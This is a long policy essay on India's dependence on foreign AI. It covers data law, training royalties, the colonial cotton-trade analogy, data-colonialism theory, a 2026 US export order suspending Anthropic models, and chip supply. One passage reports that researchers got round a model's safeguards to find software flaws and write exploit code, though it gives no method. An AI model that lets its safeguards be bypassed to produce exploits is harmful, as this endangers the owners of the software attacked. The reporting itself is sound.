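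The Act applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in India, wherever their servers are. A company that relies on consent will have to explain what data it wants and why, and offer the explanation in English or any of India's official languages. Consent must be specific and involve a "clear affirmative action", and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A training setting that is on by default and several menus deep probably would not meet that standard. The Act also requires a parent's permission for anyone under 18, which affects many of ChatGPT's potential student users. Fines for the worst failures can reach ₹250 crore.

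India's data protection law does not require ordinary chats to stay in India. Companies may send personal data to any country unless the government restricts transfers there. The rules also let the government set conditions on giving the data to foreign states and require the largest data handlers to keep specified kinds of personal data in India. Some sectors have stricter rules. For example, the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store payment data only in India since 2018.

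The Act's biggest limitation, from Raghavan's point of view, is that it protects individuals, whereas he objects to India as a whole giving something away. If OpenAI removes the woman's name, village and anything else that could identify her, her question about wheat is no longer personal data, and the company can train on it freely. From a few billion such messages, foreign developers could learn a great deal about how Indians speak and what they need without breaking the law. The Act gives India no claim to its citizens' anonymous questions.

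### Royalties for training

Another proposal would make AI developers pay for Indian material, though not for users' conversations. In December 2025 a committee set up by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, which handles copyright, recommended giving developers an automatic licence to train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access. Authors, publishers and musicians could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue from the resulting systems to a central body, which would distribute the money. Nasscom, the IT industry's association, dissented, preferring to let developers train without paying unless a work's owner objected.

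The woman near Lucknow would receive nothing under this scheme. Her question is probably too short for copyright protection, and in any case OpenAI's terms already let the company use what she types. The money would go to newspapers, writers and film companies. That is defensible if the purpose is to pay for what models learn, since they get far more knowledge from published works than from chats.

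A royalty would apply to Sarvam as well as OpenAI, but a share of revenue is a fairly light charge on a small company. At an illustrative rate of 1 per cent, Sarvam would have owed about ₹45 lakh (₹4.5 million) on its revenue for the 2026 financial year. A fixed fee for every book or article would be much harder on a newcomer. Collecting a royalty from companies abroad would be difficult. When the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024 for training on its articles, one of OpenAI's first arguments was that the court had no jurisdiction because the company's servers were outside India.

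### Storage in India and control over use

Moving those servers to India would help regulators and courts reach the data and let banks meet their storage rules, but OpenAI could still train on personal chats stored in Mumbai and then run the improved model everywhere. An effective contract that forbids training would break Raghavan's loop, even if every query went to a server in Virginia.

Foreign authorities can also reach data in India if a foreign company controls it. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US investigators, with the proper legal order, demand data from providers under American jurisdiction wherever they store it. Courts can also override a company's promises. In May 2025 a New York judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case. The order lasted until September and covered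 ordinary ChatGPT accounts, whose deleted chats are usually erased within 30 days.

Contracts also depend on the supplier's competence. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that criminal marketplaces now sell prompts and answers from AI services for about $1,000 a terabyte, and that some of it exposes passwords for software repositories and the addresses of banks' core systems. They also cite a report in which the security firm Dragos raises concerns that providers have lost data or kept it despite settings that should prevent this. An Indian host could fail in the same ways, and they note that India has no mature standard for checking such companies.

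Asia Times has argued that thoughtful regulation can deal with privacy and data location, but that foreign companies' lead in research and money is a harder problem. That seems right, and it also applies to training on chats. The government could require companies to leave training switched off until a user turns it on, and pay auditors to check. This would weaken the loop more than building data centres in Mumbai would. If the rule applied to everyone, it would also limit Sarvam, which has far fewer users to ask for permission and needs their feedback more.

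## How well the comparison with colonial cotton holds

By comparing data to cotton, Raghavan presents his complaint as one about international trade. India did export raw cotton and import finished cloth for much of the nineteenth century, but by the 1920s its mills and handlooms made well over half of its cloth. Data also differs from cotton because Indian engineers can still use a conversation after OpenAI has copied it. The comparison is better suited to what India buys, because foreigners are again offering it the output of machines that do work Indians do by hand.

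### From exporting cloth to importing it

Before Lancashire had factories, India was the world's leading cotton manufacturer, and its patterns were fashionable in London. According to Broadberry and Gupta's *Cotton Textiles And The Great Divergence*, the English East India Company shipped about 140,000 pieces of cloth a year from its three main Indian centres in the late 1660s and nearly 970,000 a year in the early 1680s. In the 1790s India exported 4.5 million pieces a year, 2.2 million of them to Britain. By the 1830s Britain imported only 271,000 a year from India.

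These exports were a small part of the industry. At about ten square yards a piece, 4.5 million pieces came to 45 million yards. *Consumption of cotton cloth in India, 1795-1940* (Roy, 2011) estimates that Indians wove between 1.1 billion and 1.4 billion yards in 1795. Losing customers at home mattered far more than losing exports. The table gives Roy's estimates of the cloth supply in millions of yards and of net raw cotton exports in millions of pounds.

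| Year | Indian handlooms | Indian mills | Imported cloth | Imports as share of supply | Raw cotton exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 1,065 | 0 | 26 | 2% | 90 |
| 1840 | 1,026 | 0 | 199 | 16% | 100 |
| 1860 | 1,035 | 0 | 825 | 44% | 204 |
| 1880 | 677 | 122 | 1,334 | 63% | 442 |
| 1900 | 646 | 421 | 2,005 | 65% | 376 |
| 1920 | 931 | 1,563 | 1,511 | 38% | – |
| 1940 | 1,945 | 3,905 | 579 | 9% | – |

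Nobody measured India's cloth output in the early years, so Roy estimated it from the cotton crop. He multiplied the acres under cotton by 90 pounds an acre, subtracted exports, and allowed for cotton that went into quilts or became waste in spinning. Any error in the acreage leads to an error in the cloth estimate, so the handloom figures for 1820 and 1840 are rough. The import figures come from trade records and are more reliable. On the same assumptions, India exported about a quarter of its cotton in 1820 and three fifths in 1880.

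Indian buyers benefited from this. The price of imported cloth fell by nearly four fifths between 1820 and 1900, and cotton cloth consumption per person rose from about 5 square yards a year to 11. The losses fell on the people who had made the yarn and cloth, especially hand-spinners, who were mostly women working at home for very little. They spun 168 million pounds of yarn in 1860 and, by Roy's estimate, none in 1900.

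### A hundred years ago

Raghavan's date of "100 years ago" is a generation or two too late. Imports supplied most of India's cloth in 1880 and 1900, but only 38 per cent in 1920, when Indian mills supplied 39 per cent and handlooms 23 per cent. Elsewhere in the same paper, Roy gives a higher total for Indian production, which would reduce the share of net imports to about 31 per cent of the cloth Indians used.

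Measured by value, imports still looked large. Earl Winterton, the under-secretary of state for India, told the British Parliament that in the year to March 1926, Indian mills wove goods worth ₹44.2 crore, while India imported cotton manufactures worth ₹65.7 crore, three quarters of them from Britain (Hansard, 1927). The figure for Indian mills leaves out handloom production and all the yarn that the mills sold to handloom weavers, so it considerably understates Indian production.

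Britain was also losing the Indian cloth market. Its sales to India fell from 3.1 billion yards in 1913–14 to 1.25 billion in 1929–30, according to Hansard (1931), while Japan's rose from 9 million to 562 million. The Indian Tariff Board (1927) named Japan as a significant competitor in its examination of the troubles of the Bombay and Ahmedabad mills.

By the 1920s, little Indian cotton came back to India as Lancashire cloth. Hansard (1924) records that Britain used about 236,000 hundredweight of Indian cotton in 1922. That is 26 million pounds by weight, enough for roughly 100 million yards of cloth, or less than a tenth of what Britain was still selling India at the end of the decade. Much of India's cotton went to Japan, which grew hardly any of its own and built a large textile industry on imported cotton.

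The speech would have been more accurate with "140 years ago", and the 1920s are a more encouraging precedent for Raghavan. By then, Indian merchants had built a large cotton industry with mostly British machinery and little official help. In July 1927 the colonial government planned to remove import duties on mill machinery but refused to encourage the spinning of finer yarn, according to Hansard (1927). Sarvam depends on Nvidia's chips much as the Bombay mills depended on machine-makers in Lancashire, yet the mills took most of the market from Britain.

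### Why British cloth won

Broadberry and Gupta attribute Britain's advantage to productivity. Around 1770, a Lancashire cotton worker earned about six times as much as an Indian one but produced only two and a half times as much, so the labour in a yard of British cloth cost 2.4 times as much as in Indian cloth. By 1820, the British worker earned about five times as much but produced 16 times as much, so the labour in British cloth cost about a third as much.

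Most of the change came from machines. In 1780, English workers using the new spinning mule needed 2,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton into fine yarn. With the automatic mule of 1825, they needed 135. Broadberry and Gupta argue that high wages pushed British manufacturers to look for such machines, since they could never have matched India by copying its methods. But their figure for 1820 is an indirect estimate, which infers the growth in output per worker from falling British cloth prices and assumes that Indian methods did not change.

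Clingingsmith and Williamson (2008) argue in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India* that part of the cause lay within India. In their account, farms produced less grain as the Mughal empire broke up and droughts became more common. Grain prices rose, weavers needed higher wages to buy food, and Indian cloth became more expensive before Lancashire's factories were in full production. Roy writes that he has not seen enough evidence to accept or reject this explanation.

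In Broadberry and Gupta's data, an Indian weaver's weekly wage rose from about 1s 6d around 1770 to 2s around 1790, then stayed level until 1820. By a rough calculation, if it had stayed at 1s 6d, labour in British cloth would still have cost only about 42 per cent as much as in Indian cloth in 1820. Poor harvests may have weakened India's position in the eighteenth century, when the two countries' labour costs were closer, but they can't explain much of its later loss to British cloth.

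Prasannan Parthasarathi's *Why Europe Grew Rich and Asia Did Not* (2011) gives governments a larger role. Britain kept out Indian cloth while its manufacturers learned to imitate it, and the colonial government later did little for Indian industry. Britain banned printed calicoes from India in 1701, extended the ban to white cloth in 1721, except for re-export, and lifted it in 1774.

Broadberry and Gupta judge that the ban was neutral overall, because smugglers got round it and protection can make manufacturers lazy. They cite American cotton mills, which were protected by high tariffs in the nineteenth century and never competed abroad for long. But their own trade figures suggest that the ban had some effect. In 1772–74 Britain officially re-exported as much Indian cloth as it imported. A decade after the repeal it re-exported only 29 per cent, so British customers were openly buying the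 rest. Smugglers may previously have supplied some of that cloth, but probably not all of it.

India's colonial government abolished its remaining duties on most cotton goods in 1882. When it needed the revenue again, it settled in 1896 on a 3.5 per cent duty on imported cloth and, to satisfy Lancashire's manufacturers, an equal tax on cloth from Indian mills, which it abolished only in 1926. A government answerable to Indians would hardly have taxed Indian mills for that reason. But Japan built its cotton industry while treaties with Western powers limited its tariffs to about 5 per cent, so freedom to set tariffs wasn't essential to building one.

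The best explanation for why Indians bought British cloth is that British mills were more productive, and colonial rule helps explain why India was slow to build its own factories. In neither explanation did exporting raw cotton cause the damage. Even if India had kept all its raw cotton, spinning by hand would still have taken many times as long as spinning by machine.

### A bale of cotton and a copied question

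Cotton exports could leave Indian spinners short of cotton. During the Napoleonic wars, higher prices drew cotton away from the home market and caused what Roy calls a small-scale cotton famine. Exporting data doesn't create this kind of shortage. A woman in Lucknow who asks ChatGPT about her wheat can still ask Sarvam the same question.

Economists call such goods nonrival, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti showed in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020) that society can gain a great deal when many companies use the same data, but each company has a reason to hoard it for fear of helping competitors. Nonrivalry weakens Raghavan's comparison, because Indians still have their own questions after OpenAI collects them. Part of the comparison survives because of hoarding, since only OpenAI has millions of those questions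 in one place, with the answers and the users' reactions.

India could recover the chat data that goes to foreign AI companies more cheaply than it could have replaced a lost cotton harvest. ChatGPT lets users download their chat history, and volunteers could remove names and donate their questions to a public collection that any Indian company or university could use. OpenAI's rules against training competing models on its output would make the answers harder to use. The government could also give people a legal right to move their data between services. An earlier draft of India's data protection law included this right, but Parliament left it out of the 2023 Act.

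### What an independent government can do

India today can tax foreign AI companies, restrict what they do with data, subsidise competitors and choose what its ministries buy, and it already does some of this. These powers are the largest difference from the colonial period, when the government in Calcutta, and later Delhi, answered to London. Indian nationalists' main economic complaint was broader than cloth. Dadabhai Naoroji argued in *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India* (1901) that Britain drained the country by making Indians pay for debts, officials' pensions and other charges abroad. By contrast, Indians are not required to pay OpenAI, and most of its users in India use it for free.

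An ordinary tariff would be a poor tool here, because a 15 per cent duty adds nothing to the price of a free chatbot. Rules about training or public spending on computing are more useful. India's freedom to set policy also has limits. In 2025 it scrapped a 6 per cent levy on payments to foreign companies for online advertising while negotiating over trade with Washington, which had long objected to such taxes. India made that choice itself, but under pressure from a much larger customer. Such pressure is a real constraint, though a much weaker one than colonial rule, when a foreign government wrote India's tariff.

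### Who loses work

British cloth took customers from existing Indian spinners and weavers. It is less clear whom ChatGPT replaces in India. Some translators, private tutors and junior programmers probably do lose work, but an illiterate farmer who asks about crop disease by voice may have had no adviser before. Indian AI companies may also lose, since they might have grown if foreign companies hadn't given their products away. Their case depends on the argument for protecting new industries.

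The 5.4 million people in IT services and back offices are the most exposed, and they resemble an earlier generation of cotton workers than the one in Raghavan's speech. India's cloth exporters lost most of their British sales between the 1790s and the 1830s because machines had cancelled out the advantage of low Indian wages, though their sales to other countries held up. AI could cancel out the same advantage for Indian software firms. If an American programmer earns five times as much as one in Pune, she becomes the cheaper choice once she produces more than five times as much.

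However, Indian programmers can buy the same AI, in which case the ratio may not change. Indian weavers in 1820 had no such option because Britain banned the export of most textile machinery until 1843. The greater danger is that AI lets a client in Ohio get the job done with so little labour that wages hardly matter.

Cloth is also a misleading comparison because people mostly consume it, whereas programmers use models to make other things. Yarn is a closer comparison. Machine-spun yarn ruined the hand-spinners but gave handloom weavers a cheaper material, and the weavers' output tripled from 1900 to 1940, almost entirely using machine-spun yarn. A firm in Pune that builds products on foreign models is in the weavers' position, while someone paid to write routine code by hand is in the spinners'. Nilekani is betting that India has more people in the weavers' position. The history gives him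 some support, though the weavers took about a century to return to their 1820 output.

### What the raw material is worth

In 1880 exporters sold a pound of Indian cotton for about sixpence. By Roy's ratios, a pound of cotton made three quarters of a pound of yarn, and a pound of yarn made 5.2 yards of cloth, so a pound of cotton made 3.9 yards. That much imported cloth cost India about a shilling, at about threepence a yard. India therefore had to sell two pounds of cotton to buy back the cloth made from one. In 1820, when imported cloth was much more expensive, it would have had to sell about ten pounds of cotton.

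A similar calculation for AI needs a price for conversations, but no proper market for them exists. Criminals charge $1,000 a terabyte for stolen prompts and answers. An Indian who sends ChatGPT 26 messages a week, the worldwide average in 2025, sends about 1,350 a year. If each question and answer takes up two kilobytes, a year of these chats would sell for 26 paise at the criminals' price. A Go subscription, the finished product, costs ₹4,788 a year.

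Reddit's deal with Google implies a much higher price. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay the American discussion site about $60 million a year for its content, which then ran to some 17 billion posts and comments, or about a third of a cent for each. At that rate, the Indian user's messages would be worth ₹450 a year. This is surely too high, because people on Reddit supply answers as well as questions.

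Raw cotton made up half the price of the cloth, while on these figures data makes up less than a tenth of the price of a subscription, and possibly almost none of it. Most of the value comes from the engineers, the chips and the vast amount of text used to train the model, to which any one user adds almost nothing. India would therefore earn little by charging for its data, and keeping the data in the country would not by itself create much of an AI industry.

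Unlike a subscriber, the average Indian user paid only about ₹14 a year through the app at last spring's rate. OpenAI would get far more from that user in data than in money if the data is worth the Reddit price, but hardly anything from either if it is worth the criminals' price. Whether Indians are giving away something valuable in return for the free service depends almost entirely on which price is closer to what their data is worth.

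### What India pays and earns

Official trade statistics don't list payments for foreign AI separately. In the spring, Indians were spending at a rate of roughly $50 million a year through ChatGPT's app, but that excludes companies that buy access for their own software. Kumar estimates that India uses a few trillion tokens a day, mostly imported, which allows a rough guess at the total. Three trillion a day would cost about $160 million a year at the price of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $4.9 billion at the $4.50 per million tokens that Sarvam quoted for GPT-5.4 Mini. The true figure is probably between the two, although heavy use of more expensive models could take it higher.

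India exported about $190 billion of software services in the 2023–24 financial year, according to the Reserve Bank of India. That is nearly 40 times the higher estimate of its AI bill, and some of the AI it buys is used to produce the services it exports. In the year to March 1926, by contrast, India imported almost seven times as much cotton manufacture as it exported, according to Hansard.

This could change quickly, especially if exports fall. A 3 per cent fall in software exports would cost India more than that entire higher AI bill. If AI did make India poorer, the most likely reason would be that foreign clients had stopped buying Indian labour, which would happen whether or not Indians used ChatGPT.

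### Data colonialism

Some scholars apply the word "colonialism" to data more literally than Raghavan does. Media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias set out a theory of data colonialism in a 2019 article and in their book *The Costs of Connection* the same year. They argue that technology companies now take the details of human life as if they were free for the taking, just as colonisers once took land and labour. They compare an app's terms of service with the Requerimiento, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people in the Americas who could not understand it.

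In their theory, the companies may be American or Chinese, and the colonised include an office worker in Chicago whose employer tracks every keystroke, so the theory isn't mainly about one country exploiting another.

In 2019 María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord objected that colonialism involved conquest and physical violence, which collecting data does not. Stefano Calzati, who examined Chinese technology in Africa, argued in 2021 that Couldry and Mejias's theory was too universal and should account more for what particular states do. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonialism's methods varied greatly over five centuries, and that they are comparing what it did, which was to take resources on a huge scale and build an economic order on them. They add that the new data-based order builds on inequalities left by the colonial one.

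The reply answers the complaint about violence reasonably well, but it makes the theory less useful to Raghavan. If taking data from daily life is wrong, it is still wrong when an Indian company does it. On this view, the farmers whose data Bengaluru-based Sarvam collected for the agriculture ministry could also have been wronged, depending on what they had agreed to and who could use the results.

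Michael Kwet's account of "digital colonialism", also from 2019, fits Raghavan's warning better. Writing mainly about South Africa, Kwet argued that American companies dominate poorer countries by owning the software, hardware and networks those countries depend on, much as colonial powers once owned the railways. In this account the owner's nationality matters, and the harm is dependence, which leads to data collection among other things. Raghavan said something very similar in February, before he brought in cotton or ChatGPT. The argument works even if Indian conversations are worth little and India hasn't lost them, but it requires foreign owners to have power over India that they could use. Railway companies had that kind of power because a country could hardly run trains on anyone else's track.

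## Could India be cut off from foreign AI?

The United States government has already used the kind of power Kwet described. On 12 June 2026, its Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models at the time, and Indians could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. The government wasn't targeting India, and the interruption seems to have done little damage there. A longer or more selective interruption could do much more damage, but most Indian organisations could protect themselves for far less than it costs to train a model.

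### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June, three days before the order. They were versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend software against attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards. They had used the model to find several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them.

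The government's letter arrived at 5.21pm in Washington, which was 2.51am on Saturday in India. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those who worked for Anthropic. Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, so the order covered an Indian engineer in California as well as one in Pune. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

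Indian users had other models available. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026) confirmed that the company's other models would stay available, and the order did not apply to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic later found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 was no more dangerous than other models, but the result also suggests that Indian programmers had adequate substitutes for routine security work. Hardly anyone could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. The same order would have been much more disruptive if it had applied to a model that Indian banks had been using for two years.

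Mythos was harder to replace, but most Indian firms that wanted it had never had access. In April, three large payment firms, Razorpay, Pine Labs and Paytm's parent company, asked Anthropic for early access to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). In early June, NDTV Profit reported that India had joined a select group of countries with access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version. The June order came days later, according to The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India, US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend*.

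Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then withdrew the controls on both models and said neither still needed an export licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned to some American organisations, while Anthropic continued to discuss foreign members of Glasswing with the government. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, reported that Washington had kept its export restrictions on Mythos 5. Lutnick's announcement contradicts this account of the legal position, but the practical result was the same for an Indian bank without access.

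India was clearly not the target, since the order applied to every foreign nationality and the dispute was about Anthropic's safeguards. This is only partly reassuring, because good relations with Washington did not protect India and, without an earlier quarrel, India had no warning. The order's breadth may even have helped India, because American customers had lost Fable 5 too, which gave the government reason to settle quickly. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners alone, and fewer American voters and businesses would care how long it lasted.

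### Reactions in India

Aakrit Vaish, founder of the Indian AI investment platform Activate, said that the order "completely changes things" and that he would encourage the companies he backs to rely less on a few American suppliers. Vijay Rayapati runs Atomicwork, which has about 25 employees in the United States and most of its product engineers in Bengaluru. In *As Anthropic suspends access to new models, India debates its AI future*, he told Singh (2026) that any company whose AI team included people who were not US citizens was "at a competitive disadvantage". That wasn't quite true in June, because American teams lost the models too, but it would be if companies could enforce such an order by nationality.

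The order also prompted much larger proposals. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of Infosys, called for a fund of ₹500 billion a year, and Sridhar Vembu of the software company Zoho wanted India to turn to open-source models, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026). Pai's fund would be about 24 times the IndiaAI Mission's average annual budget. *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (Business Today, 2026) reported that Kumar, who had just given that warning, called the ban "a good instigation" for people to recognise the need for sovereignty. Sarvam announced its $234 million funding round the next day.

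By early July the IT ministry had taken a more modest step and was using other advanced models to test critical code for weaknesses. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, told a conference that these models were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". Gupta's report doesn't cite a test to support that figure, but the ministry had a working alternative within weeks without having to train one.

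Companies were meanwhile evaluating open-weight Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen. Experts told Gupta that businesses that switched were unlikely to return quickly, because they would have to repeat their performance tests and regulatory approvals. American AI companies could therefore lose Indian customers permanently after even a short ban, which gives them a reason to lobby against the next one. Jaspreet Bindra of AI & Beyond said Washington might see widespread use of Chinese models as a geopolitical signal.

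### What Washington has promised

Indian officials raised the ban in late June at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that is trying to build AI supply chains without China. India had joined in February, according to India Gazette's *US-India ties single-most consequential bilateral relationship*. Krishnan left with what he considered an assurance that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", he told Seth in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (2026). In ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), he said the assurance applied to "trusted partners".

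The words "once it is provided" leave Washington free to withhold a model from the start, and a government can change its mind about whom it trusts. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary for economic affairs, was also more guarded in public. ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026) quotes him describing "a gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models, but does not quote him promising never to withdraw one. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should not settle for "discretionary access" and should ask for the treatment that allies get, or at least for published rules. A written commitment to several months' notice would help an Indian hospital more than a general assurance of friendship, though a government would surely keep an exception for emergencies.

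American policy is moving towards checking models before release. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that matter for national security. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and an analysis in Lawfare in October 2026 called the result a licensing system in practice. If officials find problems before a model is released, they will have less reason to withdraw one that people already use. Indians would then be less likely to lose a service suddenly, but more likely to get the best models months after Americans do.

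### A refinery without email

An Indian company can also lose a foreign service because of a government that controls neither the company nor its supplier. On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, which runs a refinery in Gujarat with about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of Nayara. Four days later Microsoft, an American company with a large business in Europe, suspended Nayara's email and Teams accounts.

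Nayara had paid for its licences, and neither India nor the United States had imposed sanctions on it. It moved its email to the Indian company Rediff and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, complaining that it had also lost access to its own data. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July and Nayara dropped the case, so the court never decided whether Microsoft was entitled to suspend the services.

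Email is among the easiest digital services to replace because every provider uses the same standards. AI models are less interchangeable, but replacing one is still easier than replacing a system that holds years of records. A company in Nayara's position today would probably be hurt more by losing access to its documents than by losing its chatbot. The US government's promises to Krishnan would also be of little help to it, since the sanctions came from the EU. Companies with Russian or Iranian owners have the most reason to prepare for a cutoff, and they would need a supplier that does little business in Europe or America.

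### Chip sales

Running AI models in India requires chips, and almost all the suitable ones come from American companies. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into groups and would have put India in the middle one. India would have had a default ceiling of roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs through 2027, though approved data-centre companies could have exceeded it. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* argued that the approval process would tie Indian data centres to American suppliers and make it costly to switch to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

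The rule would mainly have affected companies trying to train large models, the part of the industry that Raghavan wants India to build. It would have hardly affected ordinary users of AI. According to a column in Business Standard, Indian firms could still have rented servers abroad, bought less powerful chips for running models, and imported up to about 1,700 H100s each a year, worth roughly $42 million. But Sarvam trained its 105-billion-parameter model on a cluster of 4,096 H100s, more than twice that allowance.

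The Trump administration did not enforce the rule. In June 2026 the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained that sales to companies with a headquarters or parent in China still needed a licence, wherever the chips were going, so a sale to a Chinese-owned data centre in Mumbai would need one. Indian buyers faced no such restriction in February, according to Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs* (2026), and the US and Indian governments promised in a joint statement that month to increase trade in GPUs significantly.

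In November, the United States tightened its rules again by requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand, according to webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026). India is not on the list. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, Hindustan Times' *Trump administration tightens AI chip export rules to restrict China's access* (2026) reported. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation said in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026) that the four Asian countries faced curbs because they had served as transshipment networks.

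That same week, India joined another American-led agreement on AI supply chains, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Such agreements help but don't guarantee access to chips. Singapore was one of the first members of Pax Silica and was still put on the November list. India could be added too if its companies became a route for smuggling. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company in Mumbai, had shipped about $300 million of Dell servers with advanced AI processors to Russia. Strict checks on re-exports would probably help secure India's supply as much as another summit would.

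Sales can also stop without an American ban. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### Three ways to get AI

An Indian organisation can use a foreign service over the internet, run a foreign open-weight model in India, or run an Indian model there. The table compares what would happen to the organisation with each option in four situations.

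| Situation | Foreign service | Foreign open-weight model in India | Indian model in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier withdraws its service | Access ends at once, and users must find another supplier | The model keeps working, and another host can run it if the first one stops | The same, if the weights are public or the user has a copy |
| New versions stop | Users have the old version until the supplier retires it | The old version keeps working but falls behind | Indian engineers can train a new one if they have enough money and chips |
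| Chip sales to India stop | No direct effect, because the chips are abroad | Existing chips keep working, but capacity can't grow | The same, and training a new version becomes much harder |
| The supplier doubles its price | Users pay or switch to another service | Users move to a cheaper host | The same if the weights are public; otherwise users pay or switch to another model |

Running a model in India would have protected its users from an order like the one in June, no matter who had trained the model. Training a model in India adds an important benefit only if foreign developers stop publishing new versions of theirs.

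A ban on chip sales would hurt users of foreign services least. An Indian bank that used ChatGPT could keep using it, while Sarvam would have to manage with the GPUs it already had. But an American government that stopped chip sales would probably also restrict India's access to American models, and the bank would then be worse off than Sarvam's customers.

A price rise is more likely than a ban, though less dramatic. Competition between hosts protects users of open models well unless chips become more expensive, because every host would then have to pass on the cost.

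### What Sarvam still needs from Nvidia

Sarvam owns the weights of its models, and no foreign government can withdraw them. But the company depends on Nvidia, one of its investors, for chips, networking equipment and software.

Software makes it hard to change chips. Sarvam could move a model's weights to any machine with enough memory, but the model also needs small programs, called kernels, to do its arithmetic efficiently on a particular chip. Engineers usually write kernels for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA programming tools and adjust them to the chip's memory and processors. If Sarvam switched to another company's chips, it would have to write new kernels or use someone else's, and work out again what was slowing the model down. The main alternative, AMD, is also American. Huawei is a non-American option, but India has kept it out of its 5G mobile networks for security reasons and would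 probably not want its chips in a sovereign data centre.

The United States has restricted India's access to advanced computers before. In the 1980s it refused to sell India one of the more powerful Cray supercomputers, and in 1988 the Indian government set up a centre to build its own. The centre finished the PARAM 8000 in 1991. India could now design a supercomputer, but it still needed foreign chips, and the PARAM 8000 used processors from the British company Inmos.

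Dependence on foreign chips is slower to cause harm than dependence on a foreign service. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours, whereas a ban on chip sales would leave Sarvam with about 2,000 working Blackwell chips. Nvidia says that its chips contain no remote off switch. Some would break down over time. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty GPUs and their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days. If each interruption had permanently destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of its chips a year. At that rate, Sarvam would still have around 1,500 of its 2,000 chips after three years. The true loss would be smaller, because engineers can repair or restart many faulty chips.

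The ban would do more harm by preventing growth. Without new chips, Sarvam would have to choose between serving customers and training its next model. Owning the model gives India perhaps three to five years to find other chips or settle the dispute. That is much better than a few hours, but an independent supply of AI would also require chips that Washington can't withhold.

### How likely a cut-off is, and what it would cost

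The United States is unlikely to ban all AI services for India. In August 2025, during the two countries' worst trade dispute in years, it raised tariffs on most Indian goods to 50 per cent, half of that as a penalty for buying Russian oil. It did not restrict chips, cloud services or AI. American AI companies also regard India as one of their most important markets, although they have less to lose there than the number of users suggests because Indian users spend little.

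Indians are much more likely to wait for some of the best models than to be cut off entirely, and models that can find security flaws are the most likely to arrive late. The payment companies already had to wait when they asked for Mythos in April. A dispute in Washington could also plausibly cause short interruptions, as one already has, and a few companies may lose services because of who their shareholders are, as Nayara did.

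The cost of losing a service depends heavily on how long users take to replace it. Suppose a bank loses ₹1 million for each day without its foreign model and needs 90 days to install another. A 19-day interruption would cost it ₹19 million. A two-year interruption would cost ₹90 million, because the bank would have a replacement after 90 days. If it had an equally good substitute that it could start using in two days, it would lose ₹2 million in either case.

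If the two-year interruption has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, the substitute saves the bank an average of ₹4.4 million a year. The bank should be willing to spend up to that much a year on the substitute, and somewhat more if a long failure could ruin its reputation. These numbers are invented, but few plausible ones would justify a single bank training its own model. A government has a stronger case for paying, because thousands of organisations could lose the same service on the same day and would all be looking for engineers to help them switch.

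### Cheaper insurance

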